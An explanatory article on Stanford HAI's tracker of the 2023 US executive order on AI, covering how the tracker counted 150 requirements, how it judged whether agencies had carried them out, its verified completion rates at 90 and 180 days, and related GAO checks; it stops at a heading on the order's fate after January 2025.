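# Stanford HAI's tracker of the 2023 US executive order on AI: what it counted, what it could confirm, and what became of the order

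## The 2023 executive order and Stanford's count of its 150 requirements

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on AI policy, on 30 October 2023, and his successor, Donald Trump, revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order gave federal agencies many AI-related tasks, most with deadlines. On 16 November 2023, researchers at Stanford University published a spreadsheet that split the order into 150 requirements so that anyone could track whether agencies met them. Three Stanford groups ran this tracker: the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the RegLab (which works on government and regulation), and the Center for Research on Foundation Models.

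### What Biden ordered

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds agencies as law, but it relies on powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order.

The order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with eight principles covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Sections 4 to 11 set tasks under each principle, which vary in size. One large task was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for developing AI safely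 and for "red-teaming" it, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. A smaller task was for the Labor Department to ask the public which occupations lack enough qualified American workers.

The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, over which Congress gave the White House less control. Biden encouraged these agencies to act but did not require them to.

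The order affected private companies mostly indirectly, through rules and guidance that agencies were to write. The clearest exception was for developers of the largest AI models. Biden directed the Commerce Department to make them report their training plans and safety-test results, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most models then in use had needed fewer, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a summary from Congress's research service.

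Most deadlines ran from the day of signing, in days. The calendar looks like this, with one task for each date:

| Days from signing | Date | Example of a task due |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14 December 2023 | Labor Department asks the public about occupations short of workers |
| 90 | 28 January 2024 | Commerce Department requires reports from developers of the largest models |
| 120 | 27 February 2024 | Patent office publishes guidance on inventions made with AI |
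| 150 | 28 March 2024 | Treasury reports on AI-related cybersecurity at financial institutions |
| 180 | 27 April 2024 | Homeland Security reports on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| 270 | 26 July 2024 | NIST issues its guidelines for safe development and red-teaming |
| 365 | 29 October 2024 | Attorney General reports on AI in criminal justice |
| 540 | 22 April 2025 | National Science Foundation sets up four new AI research institutes |

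Some deadlines depended on when an earlier task was finished. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework, within 180 days of the White House science office finishing that framework. Harris and Jaikaran, writing before it existed, assumed the office would finish on time and dated the agencies' deadline 24 October 2024. The office published the framework on 29 April, two days late, so the tracker lists 26 October. The longest sequence concerned the labelling of AI-made content. Commerce had 240 days to report on the available techniques and another 180 to turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label their own material. Together these steps were allowed 600 days, which put the final deadline at 21 June 2025, five months after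 Biden's term ended.

### Why Stanford was counting

In autumn 2022, Christie Lawrence and Daniel Ho, two of the people behind the tracker, worked with Isaac Cui to check whether the government had implemented two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 covered research, data, standards and regulation. The Trustworthy AI Order of 2020 covered the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish inventories of those uses. The act covered guidance, staffing and a centre of expertise. The white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* came out in December 2022, and a conference paper followed in summer 2023.

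The method was laborious and simple. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, describe how they picked out every instruction in the three texts ("shall publish", "shall consider" and so on), gave each its own line, and then searched public material for signs that somebody had carried it out. A task that an agency finished late still counted as implemented, and where the evidence was ambiguous they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. The results were poor all the same:

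| Law | Requirements | Verified as implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 (13%) | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 | 26 |

(The paper's running text gives 11 of 45 in place of 12, but its breakdown by law adds up to 12, and only 12 makes 27%.)

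More than half of the lines are marked "unknown", so the count reflects disclosure at least as much as performance. An agency may have done the work without disclosing it. In other cases that explanation is hard to believe. The Leadership Order required agencies with regulatory powers to post a plan for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues found 41 agencies that were probably subject to this requirement, but only five had posted anything. One of the five, the Energy Department, had written "None" in every section. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies that independent researchers already knew to be using AI, 23 had published no inventory of it. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the face-matching system it used for travellers, but the system did not appear in its parent department's inventory.

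The 2023 order set dozens of deadlines. In *By the Numbers* (2023), the article that launched the tracker, the Stanford HAI team recalled that in earlier orders, tasks with deadlines had "a considerably higher rate" of verified implementation than the rest. "Considerably" overstates the gap. In the Leadership Order, 5 of 11 tasks with a deadline were verified as implemented, against 4 of 12 without one. In the Trustworthy AI Order, the figures were 2 of the 11 that had fallen due and none of the 5 without a deadline. The combined rates are 32% and 24%, based on only 39 tasks. With the AI in Government Act included, where agencies missed all four deadlines, the rates are nearly equal, at 7 of 26 and 5 of 19. Tasks with a deadline and a definite product are also easier to check, which could explain some of the gap in verified rates even if agencies completed both kinds of task equally often.

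Congress wrote the inventory duty into statute through the defence authorisation act for 2023. Lawrence and colleagues report this but rightly claim no credit, since the act passed in the same month that their white paper came out. They have a better case for having influenced the agencies. After the white paper, eight bodies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, posted an inventory or an explanation. Stanford HAI attributed this partly to the pressure of public tracking. On its project page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, it says the work is meant to promote public accountability and transparency. So when Biden signed a much longer order, the team had a method ready and some reason to think that using it in public would help.

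### From legal text to 150 lines

The 2023 tracker took over the older study's sorting of tasks into types. Lawrence and colleagues define the types as follows:

- A time-boxed requirement obliges an agency to produce a document or achieve an outcome by a specified date.
- An open-ended requirement also has a definite product or outcome, but no date.
- An ongoing requirement calls for regular or continuous action, often with no particular product at the end: agencies "shall pursue" an aim, or "shall prioritize" certain grants. Annual duties without a fixed date belong here too.

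The spreadsheet that Stanford HAI and its partners built has fifteen columns. One line covers Section 4.3(a)(ii), which requires the Treasury to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. It lists the section number, a shorthand for the section ("Safety") and a narrower policy area ("Critical Infrastructure and Cybersecurity"). It also lists the responsible official and department, any supporting bodies, the order's text, any related laws, and a note that the report must be public. The requirement is classed as time-boxed, with a deadline of "Within 150 days" and a date of 28 March 2024. The last three columns record the task's status according to the White House, according to the responsible agency, and according to what outsiders could verify.

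The count of 150 depends on how Stanford divided up the order, because the order's paragraphs do not correspond neatly to tasks. Section 5.2(a)(i), for example, requires the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, within 90 days. It also requires other agencies to report within 45 days on what they could contribute. Stanford gave these tasks separate lines in its tracker, which seems right because they have different deadlines and fall to different agencies. Section 5.3(b) has four numbered items on how the Commerce Department should promote competition in the semiconductor industry. Stanford gave items (i) and (ii) a line each but combined (iii), on resources for small firms, with (iv), on the terms of research funding. All four fall to the same official and none has a deadline, so it is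 unclear why Stanford combined only the last two.

The count has larger oddities. NIST's guidelines for safe AI development take up one line, although they include three deliverables: a companion to NIST's risk framework for generative AI, a companion to its framework for secure software, and a new initiative on evaluating AI capabilities. Visa and immigration policy has eleven lines, several of which only require an official to "consider" something. A few of the 150 are not strictly requirements. Section 8(a), for example, merely encourages independent regulators to protect consumers from AI-related harms, but the tracker lists it as an ongoing requirement.

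Classifying the requirements by type also took judgement. Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure were due within 90 days and then every year, so the tracker labels that requirement both time-boxed and ongoing. Stanford counts such hybrids as time-boxed in its percentages. The tracker lists the Commerce Department's duty to define which models fall under the reporting rules as open-ended, but Harris and Jaikaran give it a due date of 28 January 2024.

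Other counts of the order's requirements produced different totals. Harris and Jaikaran refer to "more than 100 specific actions", while Public Citizen's *EO on AI*, a separate list of tasks, lead agencies and deadlines, has 112 rows. The lists nearly agree on safety, with 30 lines at Stanford, 28 rows at Public Citizen and 27 requirements in Harris and Jaikaran's summary. They differ more on Section 5, which covers innovation and competition, where Stanford has 36 lines and the other two lists have 18 and 21. Some of the difference arises because Harris and Jaikaran set out to list only tasks with explicit deliverables and due dates, and the rest comes from how finely each list divides the text.

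### The count in November 2023

Counting this way, Stanford HAI found that the order gave more than 50 federal bodies lead responsibility for its tasks. The Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that directly supports the president, had 25 requirements, 12 of them for the director of the Office of Management and Budget. The Commerce Department had 24. Another 13 fell to all agencies or to a loosely described group, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research. Those 13 were bound to be hard to check, since no single agency's announcement could show that they had been met.

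Hiring was the largest subject in Stanford's count, with 21 requirements (14% of the total) that aimed to bring people with AI skills into the government and keep them there. The team took this partly as an admission that agencies lacked the expertise to do much of what the order required, and partly as a sign of how complicated federal hiring rules are. Safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons-related risks together accounted for 23 requirements. The article mistakenly calls Section 4, on safety, the longest section, but Section 5 has more lines in both the spreadsheet and the article's own chart.

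The deadlines struck the team most. About 108 of the 150 requirements (72%) had one, which left 42 without a date. Of the deadlines, 94% fell within a year of the signing and nearly a fifth within 90 days, with ten due before the end of 2023. The share of requirements with deadlines ranged from 90% for safety to half for workers and for privacy. Stanford HAI offered two explanations for the short deadlines. Agencies may already have had much of the work under way, or the White House may have wanted to finish as much as possible before the presidential term ended, because a new president could revoke the order.

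Stanford HAI cautioned that these raw counts do not show the whole picture, because the requirements differ so much in scale and complexity. Each of the 150 requirements counts equally. The Labor Department could meet one by publishing a request for information, while another required the Commerce Department to make some of the world's largest technology companies hand over their safety test results on an ongoing basis.

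## How the tracker decided whether a requirement had been carried out

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) contains the team's first judgements on what agencies had done. It appeared on 21 February 2024, about three weeks after the 90-day deadlines. The team last revised these judgements on 18 June 2024, using evidence gathered up to the end of May.

For each line, the team started with the White House's fact sheets, which were periodic lists of the actions it said agencies had completed under the order. The team copied the relevant sentence into the first of the tracker's three status columns. The first fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), was issued on 29 January. The White House's items did not always match Stanford's lines. For example, the White House split Homeland Security's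 single task on AI-related theft of intellectual property into three achievements, and it covered two State Department tasks with one sentence.

In the second column the team put what the responsible agency had announced, with dates. Then they looked for evidence that did not come from the fact sheet and chose a status for the third column:

- "Implemented" means that public evidence other than the fact sheet shows that the agency completed the whole task.
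- "In progress" means that the agency has done part of the task, that it is unclear how much it has done, or that the task needs continuing action.
- "Not verifiably implemented" means that the team found no conclusive public evidence of completion.

The tracker's standard for "implemented" is lower than the word may suggest, because it counts an agency's own press release as separate evidence. In many entries, the only check on the White House is a statement from a department that answers to it. This is often adequate, since a published report or draft rule is easy to confirm no matter who announces it.

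The tracker also has no status for a task that an agency plainly failed to do. Stanford's 2022 study of earlier AI orders had separate labels for "not implemented" and "unknown". In the new tracker both would fall under "not verifiably implemented".

### The rule in use

The research computing pilot in Section 5.2(a)(i) was an easy case. The White House said the National Science Foundation had launched it, and the foundation had announced the launch on 24 January 2024 and put up a website for the pilot. Partner organisations made their own announcements and news outlets covered it, so Stanford marked the requirement as implemented.

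The White House also counted Section 4.2(a)(i), on reporting by developers of the largest models, as implemented. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event on 26 January that the department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies. Stanford HAI marked the requirement in progress because Commerce had given few details and had not said which companies had to comply, and because full implementation would also require Commerce to keep collecting and evaluating the companies' information. Commerce could have resolved the first issue in a single announcement. The second reason is harder to accept, because it means the requirement could never be marked implemented, however well Commerce did its job.

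Some requirements leave almost no evidence that they were carried out. Under Section 5.1(b)(i), the State Department had until 27 February to "consider" starting work on new criteria for its Exchange Visitor Skills List, a list that affects who must go home for two years after a stay on an exchange visa. On the day of the deadline, according to Axios' *The latest AI executive order deadlines* (2024), a handful of agencies said they were on track with their immigration and research tasks. A month later, the White House reported that State had "evaluated steps" for updating the list. The team found no statement from State itself, so they marked the requirement as not verifiably implemented.

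State may well have considered the question, which is all the order required. It also had to consider letting some visa holders renew their visas inside the United States. State published a notice of a pilot programme for this in December 2023, and Stanford marked the requirement implemented. In practice, an agency could prove that it had considered something only by going ahead with it or by publishing its deliberations, and the order required neither.

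Section 6(a)(ii) raises a similar problem. It required the Labor Department to report to the president by 27 April on how well agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI. The White House said Labor had submitted the report, but the team found no mention of it from Labor and marked the requirement "not verifiably implemented". The order did not tell Labor to publish anything, so the department could have complied without leaving a public trace. Stanford could confirm other reports to the president because officials chose to release something. Homeland Security published selected findings from its report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and the Council of Economic Advisers included a chapter on AI and jobs in a published report.

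Section 8(b)(i) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set up an AI task force by 28 January. A senior HHS official told a House committee in December 2023 that the task force existed, though his written testimony did not mention it. In its February article, Stanford HAI complained that little else about the task force was public. The tracker nevertheless lists the requirement as implemented, based on media reports and the team's "interactions with HHS". That conclusion is probably right, but readers cannot check those interactions, and the team's rule required public evidence.

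### An uneven standard

Stanford was stricter with some requirements than with others. Section 5.1(g) required Homeland Security to publish a guide for foreign AI experts on their options for working in the United States, "in multiple relevant languages", and a report on how such experts had used the immigration system. The department published both. The team called the guide clear and comprehensive but found no way to switch languages, and the linked immigration pages offered easy translation only into Spanish, so the team marked the requirement as in progress.

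The tracker judged Section 6(b)(i) more leniently. This section required the Labor Department to publish principles and best practices for employers who use AI, covering "at a minimum" job displacement, labour standards and the collection of workers' data. In March 2024, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024) still described these principles as "forthcoming". A month later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said they had been "developed", but the order required the department to "develop and publish" them. As evidence of publication, Stanford cited a set of questions and answers for federal contractors about equal employment opportunity. The team noted that this guidance did not mention job displacement, but still marked the line implemented. The same guidance appears to be the evidence for Section 7.3(a), a separate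 line on discrimination in hiring by contractors, which it fits much better. By the standard applied to the immigration guide, the worker principles should have been marked in progress at best.

Two other lines are marked implemented although the team's own notes describe unfinished work. Section 4.4(b)(ii) told Commerce to "initiate an effort" to work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA. NIST signed a two-year research agreement with a non-profit consortium in February 2024, and the team wrote that the requirement was "in the process of being fulfilled". The status is defensible, because Commerce only had to start something. (The effort was also supposed to draw on the White House science office's screening framework, which came out ten weeks after NIST announced the agreement.)

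The other line, Section 5.2(g)(ii), is harder to defend. The Energy Department had to develop tools that help researchers build large AI models for science. It announced a $13 million initiative to build AI tools for speeding up permits for clean energy projects, and pointed to a web portal listing some of its existing AI tools. According to the note, this "indicates that this requirement is in progress".

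Elsewhere the team was arguably too strict. The Defense Department had 120 days to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. The White House said the department had done so. The Academies' website showed they were already choosing the study's committee, which suggests a contract existed, but the team still marked the requirement as in progress.

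Stanford was also inconsistent about duties with no end point. It marked the National Science Foundation's duty to prioritise AI education as in progress because it "requires ongoing action". The State and Homeland Security departments' duty to use their discretion to attract foreign AI talent is just as continuous, but Stanford marked it implemented, citing only a Homeland Security web page.

Most of these choices affect whether a requirement is classed as "implemented" or "in progress", so the combined total for both categories depends less on them than the count of "implemented" alone does.

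The first status column, which records whether the White House said a requirement had been implemented, treats general claims inconsistently. The White House did not specifically mention other agencies' reports on what they could contribute to the research computing pilot, but Stanford marked them as implemented according to the White House because of a general claim that agencies had met all the related deadlines. In April the White House made an even broader claim, that agencies had completed all of the 180-day actions. Yet the column has "No statement on implementation" for three immigration tasks due by then. A reader who compares the columns therefore won't see that the White House claimed agencies had completed three tasks that Stanford could not verify.

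### Finished, and finished on time

None of the statuses depends on when an agency finished. At the launch in November 2023, Stanford HAI hoped that the tracker would let people see whether agencies were meeting their deadlines, but the spreadsheet has no column for punctuality. A reader has to compare each deadline with the dates in the notes. Stanford marked all seven of these tasks implemented:

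| Task | Deadline | Date of release or announcement in the tracker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent guidance, 5.2(c)(i) | Tuesday 27 February 2024 | 12 February | 15 days early |
| Research computing pilot, 5.2(a)(i) | Sunday 28 January 2024 | 24 January | 4 days early |
| Treasury report on cybersecurity, 4.3(a)(ii) | Thursday 28 March 2024 | 27 March | 1 day early |
| Labor's request for information, 5.1(e) | Thursday 14 December 2023 | 15 December | 1 day late |
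| Cloud-provider proposal, 4.2(c) | Sunday 28 January 2024 | 29 January | 1 day late |
| Report on AI in scientific research, 5.2(h) | Saturday 27 April 2024 | 29 April | 2 days late |
| Housing guidance, 7.3(c) | Saturday 27 April 2024 | 2 May | 5 days late |

In the notes on Sections 4 to 7 of the order, the team sometimes remarked that an agency was early, but never that one was late.

Whether the cloud-provider proposal met its 28 January deadline depends on which date is used. The proposal would require American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers use their computers to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce announced it on Monday 29 January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), and it appeared in the Federal Register that day. But the printed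 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), ends with a filing time of 8:45 am on Friday 26 January. Filing puts a document on public display before it is printed, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *About Public Inspection Documents*. The proposal was therefore public two days before the deadline, although it was published a day after it.

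Stanford's dates also make no allowance for weekends. If weekend deadlines moved to the following Monday, the report on scientific research and several other products dated 29 April would be on time. The housing guidance would still be three days late based on the date the housing department announced it, although the White House listed it as "issued" on 29 April. The department may have finished the documents before announcing them, but the tracker has no earlier date.

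Some of the tracker's dates are unreliable. The third column dates Homeland Security's release of findings on weapons of mass destruction to 27 March, a month before the deadline, while the second column dates it to 29 April, two days after. The tracker dates the immigration guide to 9 May, which would make it ten weeks late, but the White House had already described it as published on 28 March. 9 May is probably when somebody at Stanford looked at the website. Labor's guidance for contractors also has two dates, 29 April in one line and 9 May in another. In other cases, the public evidence appeared later than the work itself. Agencies' reports on the research computing pilot were due by 14 December, and the tracker's earliest evidence of them is a press report from 8 January, which does not show when the agencies sent them.

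The White House's claims about timing became stronger over the year. In January and March 2024, it said that agencies had completed the tasks due so far. In April, it added that they had done so on time. By October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the year's more than one hundred actions "on schedule". But the Labor Department's request for information missed a Thursday deadline by a day. That delay hardly matters for policy, but it means that a requirement marked "implemented" in the tracker was not necessarily completed on time.

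### What missing evidence can mean

The tracker shares the main limit of the 2022 study, which is that an agency can do its work without telling anyone. Agencies had good reason to keep quiet about some tasks. Under Section 4.3(a)(i), agencies had to send Homeland Security their assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The White House said nine agencies had done so. Homeland Security released no details, and Stanford HAI accepted that publishing the assessments could harm national security. Even naming the agencies that had not finished could be sensitive, because it might reveal which were unprepared.

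Stanford marked that line "in progress", and in the final version the team wrote that they had no conclusive evidence for any agency except the Energy Department, which had published a summary. They seem to have overlooked their own entry two lines down, where they recorded that Homeland Security's safety guidelines of 26 April drew on risk assessments the responsible agencies had completed in January. The department that received the assessments had said this publicly, and the team accepted similar statements elsewhere. "In progress" may still be right, but only because the assessments are due every year.

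Stanford replied to such objections by pointing out that security does not explain every gap. The White House said that, under Section 8(c), the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI across different kinds of transport and had asked several advisory committees for advice on using AI safely. The team found no evidence for either claim beyond the fact sheet, and it is hard to see what harm an announcement would have done. The White House also said the Small Business Administration had confirmed that small firms could use its main support programmes for AI-related spending. Even more oddly, Stanford found no statement of this from the agency, although small firms would need to know about it to benefit.

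There are possible explanations besides secrecy and neglect. Stanford HAI acknowledged that the order's short deadlines left agencies little time for reporting. It also found that some agencies' AI pages had not been updated in years. AI.gov, the government's central site, had once collected agencies' AI policy information, but by early 2024 it mostly advertised jobs and gathered public comments. The team may have missed some of what agencies published.

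How strongly an unverified requirement counts against an agency depends on what the order asked for. The order told Labor to send its report on displaced workers to the president, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that Labor failed to write it. Section 5.1(c)(ii) told the State Department to set up a programme, as far as law and funding allowed, to find AI talent overseas and tell those people about jobs, research and visas in the United States. Stanford found no sign of one by the end of May 2024. By contrast with Labor's report, such a programme would be hard to run without public notice, so the lack of evidence is a fairly good reason to think that State had not set it up.

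## The tallies at 90 and 180 days, and the deadlines that were never tallied

On 29 January 2024, the day after the 90-day deadline, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had completed every task due by then. Stanford HAI counted 29 actions listed as completed in the fact sheet and matched them to 31 lines of its tracker, 21 of which had been due. Using evidence available on 8 February, the team marked 11 of the 21 as implemented (52%) and eight as in progress (38%). It could not verify the other two (10%). Those were probably the Transportation Department's working group and its requests for advice, because the team's article describes both as claims with no support beyond the fact sheet.

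The other ten items on the White House's list were not yet due or had no deadline. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also counted ten such actions, of which three were ahead of schedule and seven had no deadline. Stanford marked four of the ten as implemented and five as in progress, and could not verify the remaining one.

One of the tasks finished early belonged to the National Science Foundation, which had until 28 March to fund at least one "Regional Innovation Engine" (a local research and business partnership) that prioritised AI. It announced ten engines on 29 January. The White House gave a regenerative medicine engine as its example, while Stanford HAI pointed to a semiconductor engine in Florida that "can be considered related to AI". Neither sounds like a project that prioritises AI, so calling the task "implemented" seems generous.

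Stanford also found early work on eight requirements that the White House had not mentioned, which brought the number of lines assessed to 39. The eight probably include NIST's safety guidelines, which were not due until July. NIST had asked for public input on them in December.

### 90% or 52%

Stanford HAI opened its February article by reporting "a 90 percent success rate" on 21 requirements, counting the eight in progress along with the 11 implemented. It later referred to "the remaining 129 requirements", which treats all 21 as finished, including the two it could not verify. On its later project page, Stanford HAI uses the same data but leads by saying it "could only confirm implementation" of 11, or 52%.

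The 52% figure is the better test of the White House's claim, because the White House had said the tasks were complete. Counting "in progress" as success is a stretch, since the label can also mean that Stanford could not tell how much an agency had done. But 52% is harsh, because two of the eight requirements in progress were the reporting rules for large models and large computing clusters, which by Stanford's standard no agency could have finished in 90 days. Without those two, the rate is 11 of 19, or 58%.

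### The count at 180 days

On 29 April 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the 180-day actions on schedule. Stanford HAI confirmed 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%. That headline does not separate the other 20 into tasks in progress and tasks with no conclusive evidence. Much of the split can be worked out from the individual lines of the tracker, in which Stanford HAI used evidence up to the end of May:

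| Part of the order | Due by 27 April 2024 | Implemented | In progress | Not verifiably implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (Section 4) | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Immigration (5.1) | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Research and intellectual property (5.2) | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Workers (6) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Civil rights (7) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Health department's AI task force (8(b)(i)) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of Section 8, and Sections 9 to 11, by subtraction | 26 | 21 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
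| Whole order | 69 | 49 | 8 to 13 | 7 to 12 |

The subtraction is valid only if the 69 includes every requirement due by 27 April and the headline uses the same statuses as the final spreadsheet. If so, eight to 13 of the 20 were in progress, and Stanford could not verify the other seven to 12.

Five of the table's seven unverified lines concern immigration. Four of those five belong to the State Department, and three of the four only required the department to "consider" something. The other two unverified lines are the Labor Department's report on displaced workers and a set of best practices for hiring technical experts into law enforcement. The White House said the Office of Personnel Management had identified these practices and shared them with the appropriate agencies, which can easily be done without publishing anything.

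All 12 tasks due in the safety section had at least some public evidence, but five were incomplete or unclear. One of these required the Defense Department and Homeland Security each to run a pilot using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. Homeland Security announced that it had finished its pilot. For the Defense Department, Stanford found only a press report in which an Army Cyber Command spokesperson named the tool, so it still listed the joint task as in progress.

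Some of the rise from 52% to 71% was probably real improvement. If none of the first 21 statuses had changed, agencies would have verifiably completed 38 of the 48 newer requirements, or 79%. But the 180-day tally used evidence available 34 days after the deadline, compared with 11 days for the 90-day tally, so agencies had more time to publish and the team had more time to look.

The trend also depends on the measure. If tasks in progress count as successes, as they did in February's 90% (19 of 21), the 180-day result is between 57 and 62 of 69, or 83% to 90%. Even the top of that range is slightly below February's result. On this measure, agencies did no better at 180 days than at 90, and possibly somewhat worse, because the share of tasks with no conclusive evidence had not fallen.

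### Where the 69 comes from

On its project page, Stanford HAI describes the 69 as requirements that were due within 180 days "and claimed as completed by the White House". In February, it had counted 21 requirements due in the first 90 days and another 48 deadlines in the next 90. These add up to 69, so the denominator appears to be every requirement that had fallen due.

The White House had not claimed all of them individually. Stanford HAI recorded no specific White House statement for at least four: three immigration tasks (Sections 5.1(c)(i), 5.1(c)(ii) and 5.1(d)(i)) and Section 4.2(d). Section 4.2(d) required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies ensure that their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Commerce had proposed them three months early, in the same document as its proposal on foreign AI training. The White House described that document in January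 but mentioned only the part about training.

The 69 therefore seems to rest on the White House's general statement that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions. Holding the White House to that statement is reasonable, since "all" includes tasks it did not list. Still, a reader of the project page would assume there were 69 separate claims to check. Leaving out the four lines gives 48 of 65, or 74%, so including them makes little difference to the result.

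### The deadlines after April 2024

The White House continued to report completed actions after Stanford stopped checking its claims. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), published on 26 July, the day the 270-day actions were due, says that agencies had completed all of them on schedule. On 30 October, the White House made the same claim for the order's whole first year, counting more than one hundred actions.

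Press reports repeated these claims and sometimes overstated them. In January, the White House said only that agencies had completed the 90-day tasks, but Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported that agencies had also met the required timelines. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) quoted the October claim accurately and listed some of the newer products, including the Attorney General's report on AI in criminal justice and a health department programme to record clinical errors caused by AI. Caitlin Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reported that agencies had completed all the tasks in the order, though the White House had claimed only those due in the first year. The National Science Foundation still had until April 2025 to set up its new research institutes, and dozens of requirements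 had no deadline.

Stanford HAI last updated the tracker's statuses on 18 June 2024. Somebody later added links to the July and October fact sheets at the top of the spreadsheet, but the team did not check these against the evidence line by line, although it had done so with the earlier ones.

Stanford HAI's November 2023 figures allow an estimate of how many deadlines this left out. If 94% of the 108 deadlines fell within a year of the signing, 101 or 102 requirements were due by then. That fits the White House's "more than one hundred", although the two may have divided the tasks differently. The 180-day tally covered 69 requirements, so 32 or 33, about a third of the first-year total, never appeared in a published Stanford tally. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Nine Months of Progress*, 13 directives were still due by October. If the firm counted roughly as Stanford did, around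 20 of the missing deadlines fell between May and July.

Some of these lines have a status in the tracker because agencies started early. NIST had published drafts of its safety guidelines by the end of April, so Stanford HAI marked them as in progress. The Labor Department finished its guidance on discrimination in contractors' hiring six months before the October deadline. In April, the White House claimed that the health department had developed a strategy for AI in health care, which was not due until October, but Stanford found no independent evidence of it. Most of the other lines in Sections 4 to 7 that were due between May and October are blank.

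The blank lines include some of the order's most ambitious tasks. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether AI models could help people create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Commerce had to consult the public and then advise the president on powerful models with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to start applying the DNA-screening rule to their grantees. Stanford's 71% can't be applied to this group because many of the first 69 requirements were for a notice, a meeting or a first report, and it is unclear whether agencies did better or worse on the longer tasks.

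### A figure of 85%

Some accounts credit Stanford with finding that agencies completed about 85% of the order's requirements, but that figure does not appear in Stanford HAI's launch article, 90-day article, project page or tracker. It appears in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers AI safety and governance, on a page last updated on 30 January 2026. The figure is in a data field named "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

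Adding the implemented and in-progress requirements at 180 days gives a similar figure, 83% to 90%, as shown above; 59 of 69 would be just over 85%. But the wiki's page doesn't connect its figure to that sum, and "completed" would be the wrong word for a total that includes requirements still in progress. The verified completion rate is 71%, and it covers only the requirements due in the first 180 days.

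### Two narrower checks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own check, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (report GAO-24-107332), in September 2024. It examined 13 of the order's requirements on managing AI in government and hiring people to work on it, and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

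This is a much better result than Stanford's, but the two are compatible. The GAO covered less than a tenth of the order, and that part was fairly easy. It consisted mostly of single steps, such as convening a council of agencies' AI leaders or reviewing hiring rules, and many fell to a few central offices. The GAO also has a legal right to see agencies' records and can question their officials, so it can confirm internal memos and private meetings that Stanford could confirm only if somebody mentioned them in public. The GAO's finding is stronger evidence than Stanford's for these 13 tasks, but it doesn't show that the State Department considered new visa rules or that the Transportation Department set up its working group.

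In January 2025, Stanford researchers followed up with a Stanford HAI white paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They wrote it with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They examined a few duties across many agencies rather than following the order line by line. The main duties were appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a plan for complying with the Office of Management and Budget's March 2024 memo on the government's own use of AI.

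Using public information as of 20 October 2024, the researchers found that 86% of large agencies had filed a plan. Of 24 major agencies, 19 (79%) had met the 24 September deadline. The two figures must refer to different groups, since no whole number of agencies out of 24 comes to 86%.

Stanford HAI compares the 86% with 12% under Trump's 2019 order. The older figure matches what Lawrence and colleagues found in 2022, when five of 41 agencies had posted a plan for regulating AI. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the tasks were different. The 2019 order called for plans to regulate other people's AI, while the 2024 memo called for plans to manage the agencies' own. The newer figure also covers only large agencies, which have more staff for such work.

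Missing evidence is a stronger sign of noncompliance in this white paper than in the tracker, because the memo required agencies to post their compliance plans online. An agency with no plan on its website had almost certainly failed to comply.

Unlike the tracker, the white paper also checked whether agencies met their deadlines. Five of the 24 major agencies missed the September deadline, which came from the budget office's memo. About a month later, the White House announced that agencies had done everything on schedule, but it was counting only the deadlines in the order.

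## What happened to the order and its products after January 2025

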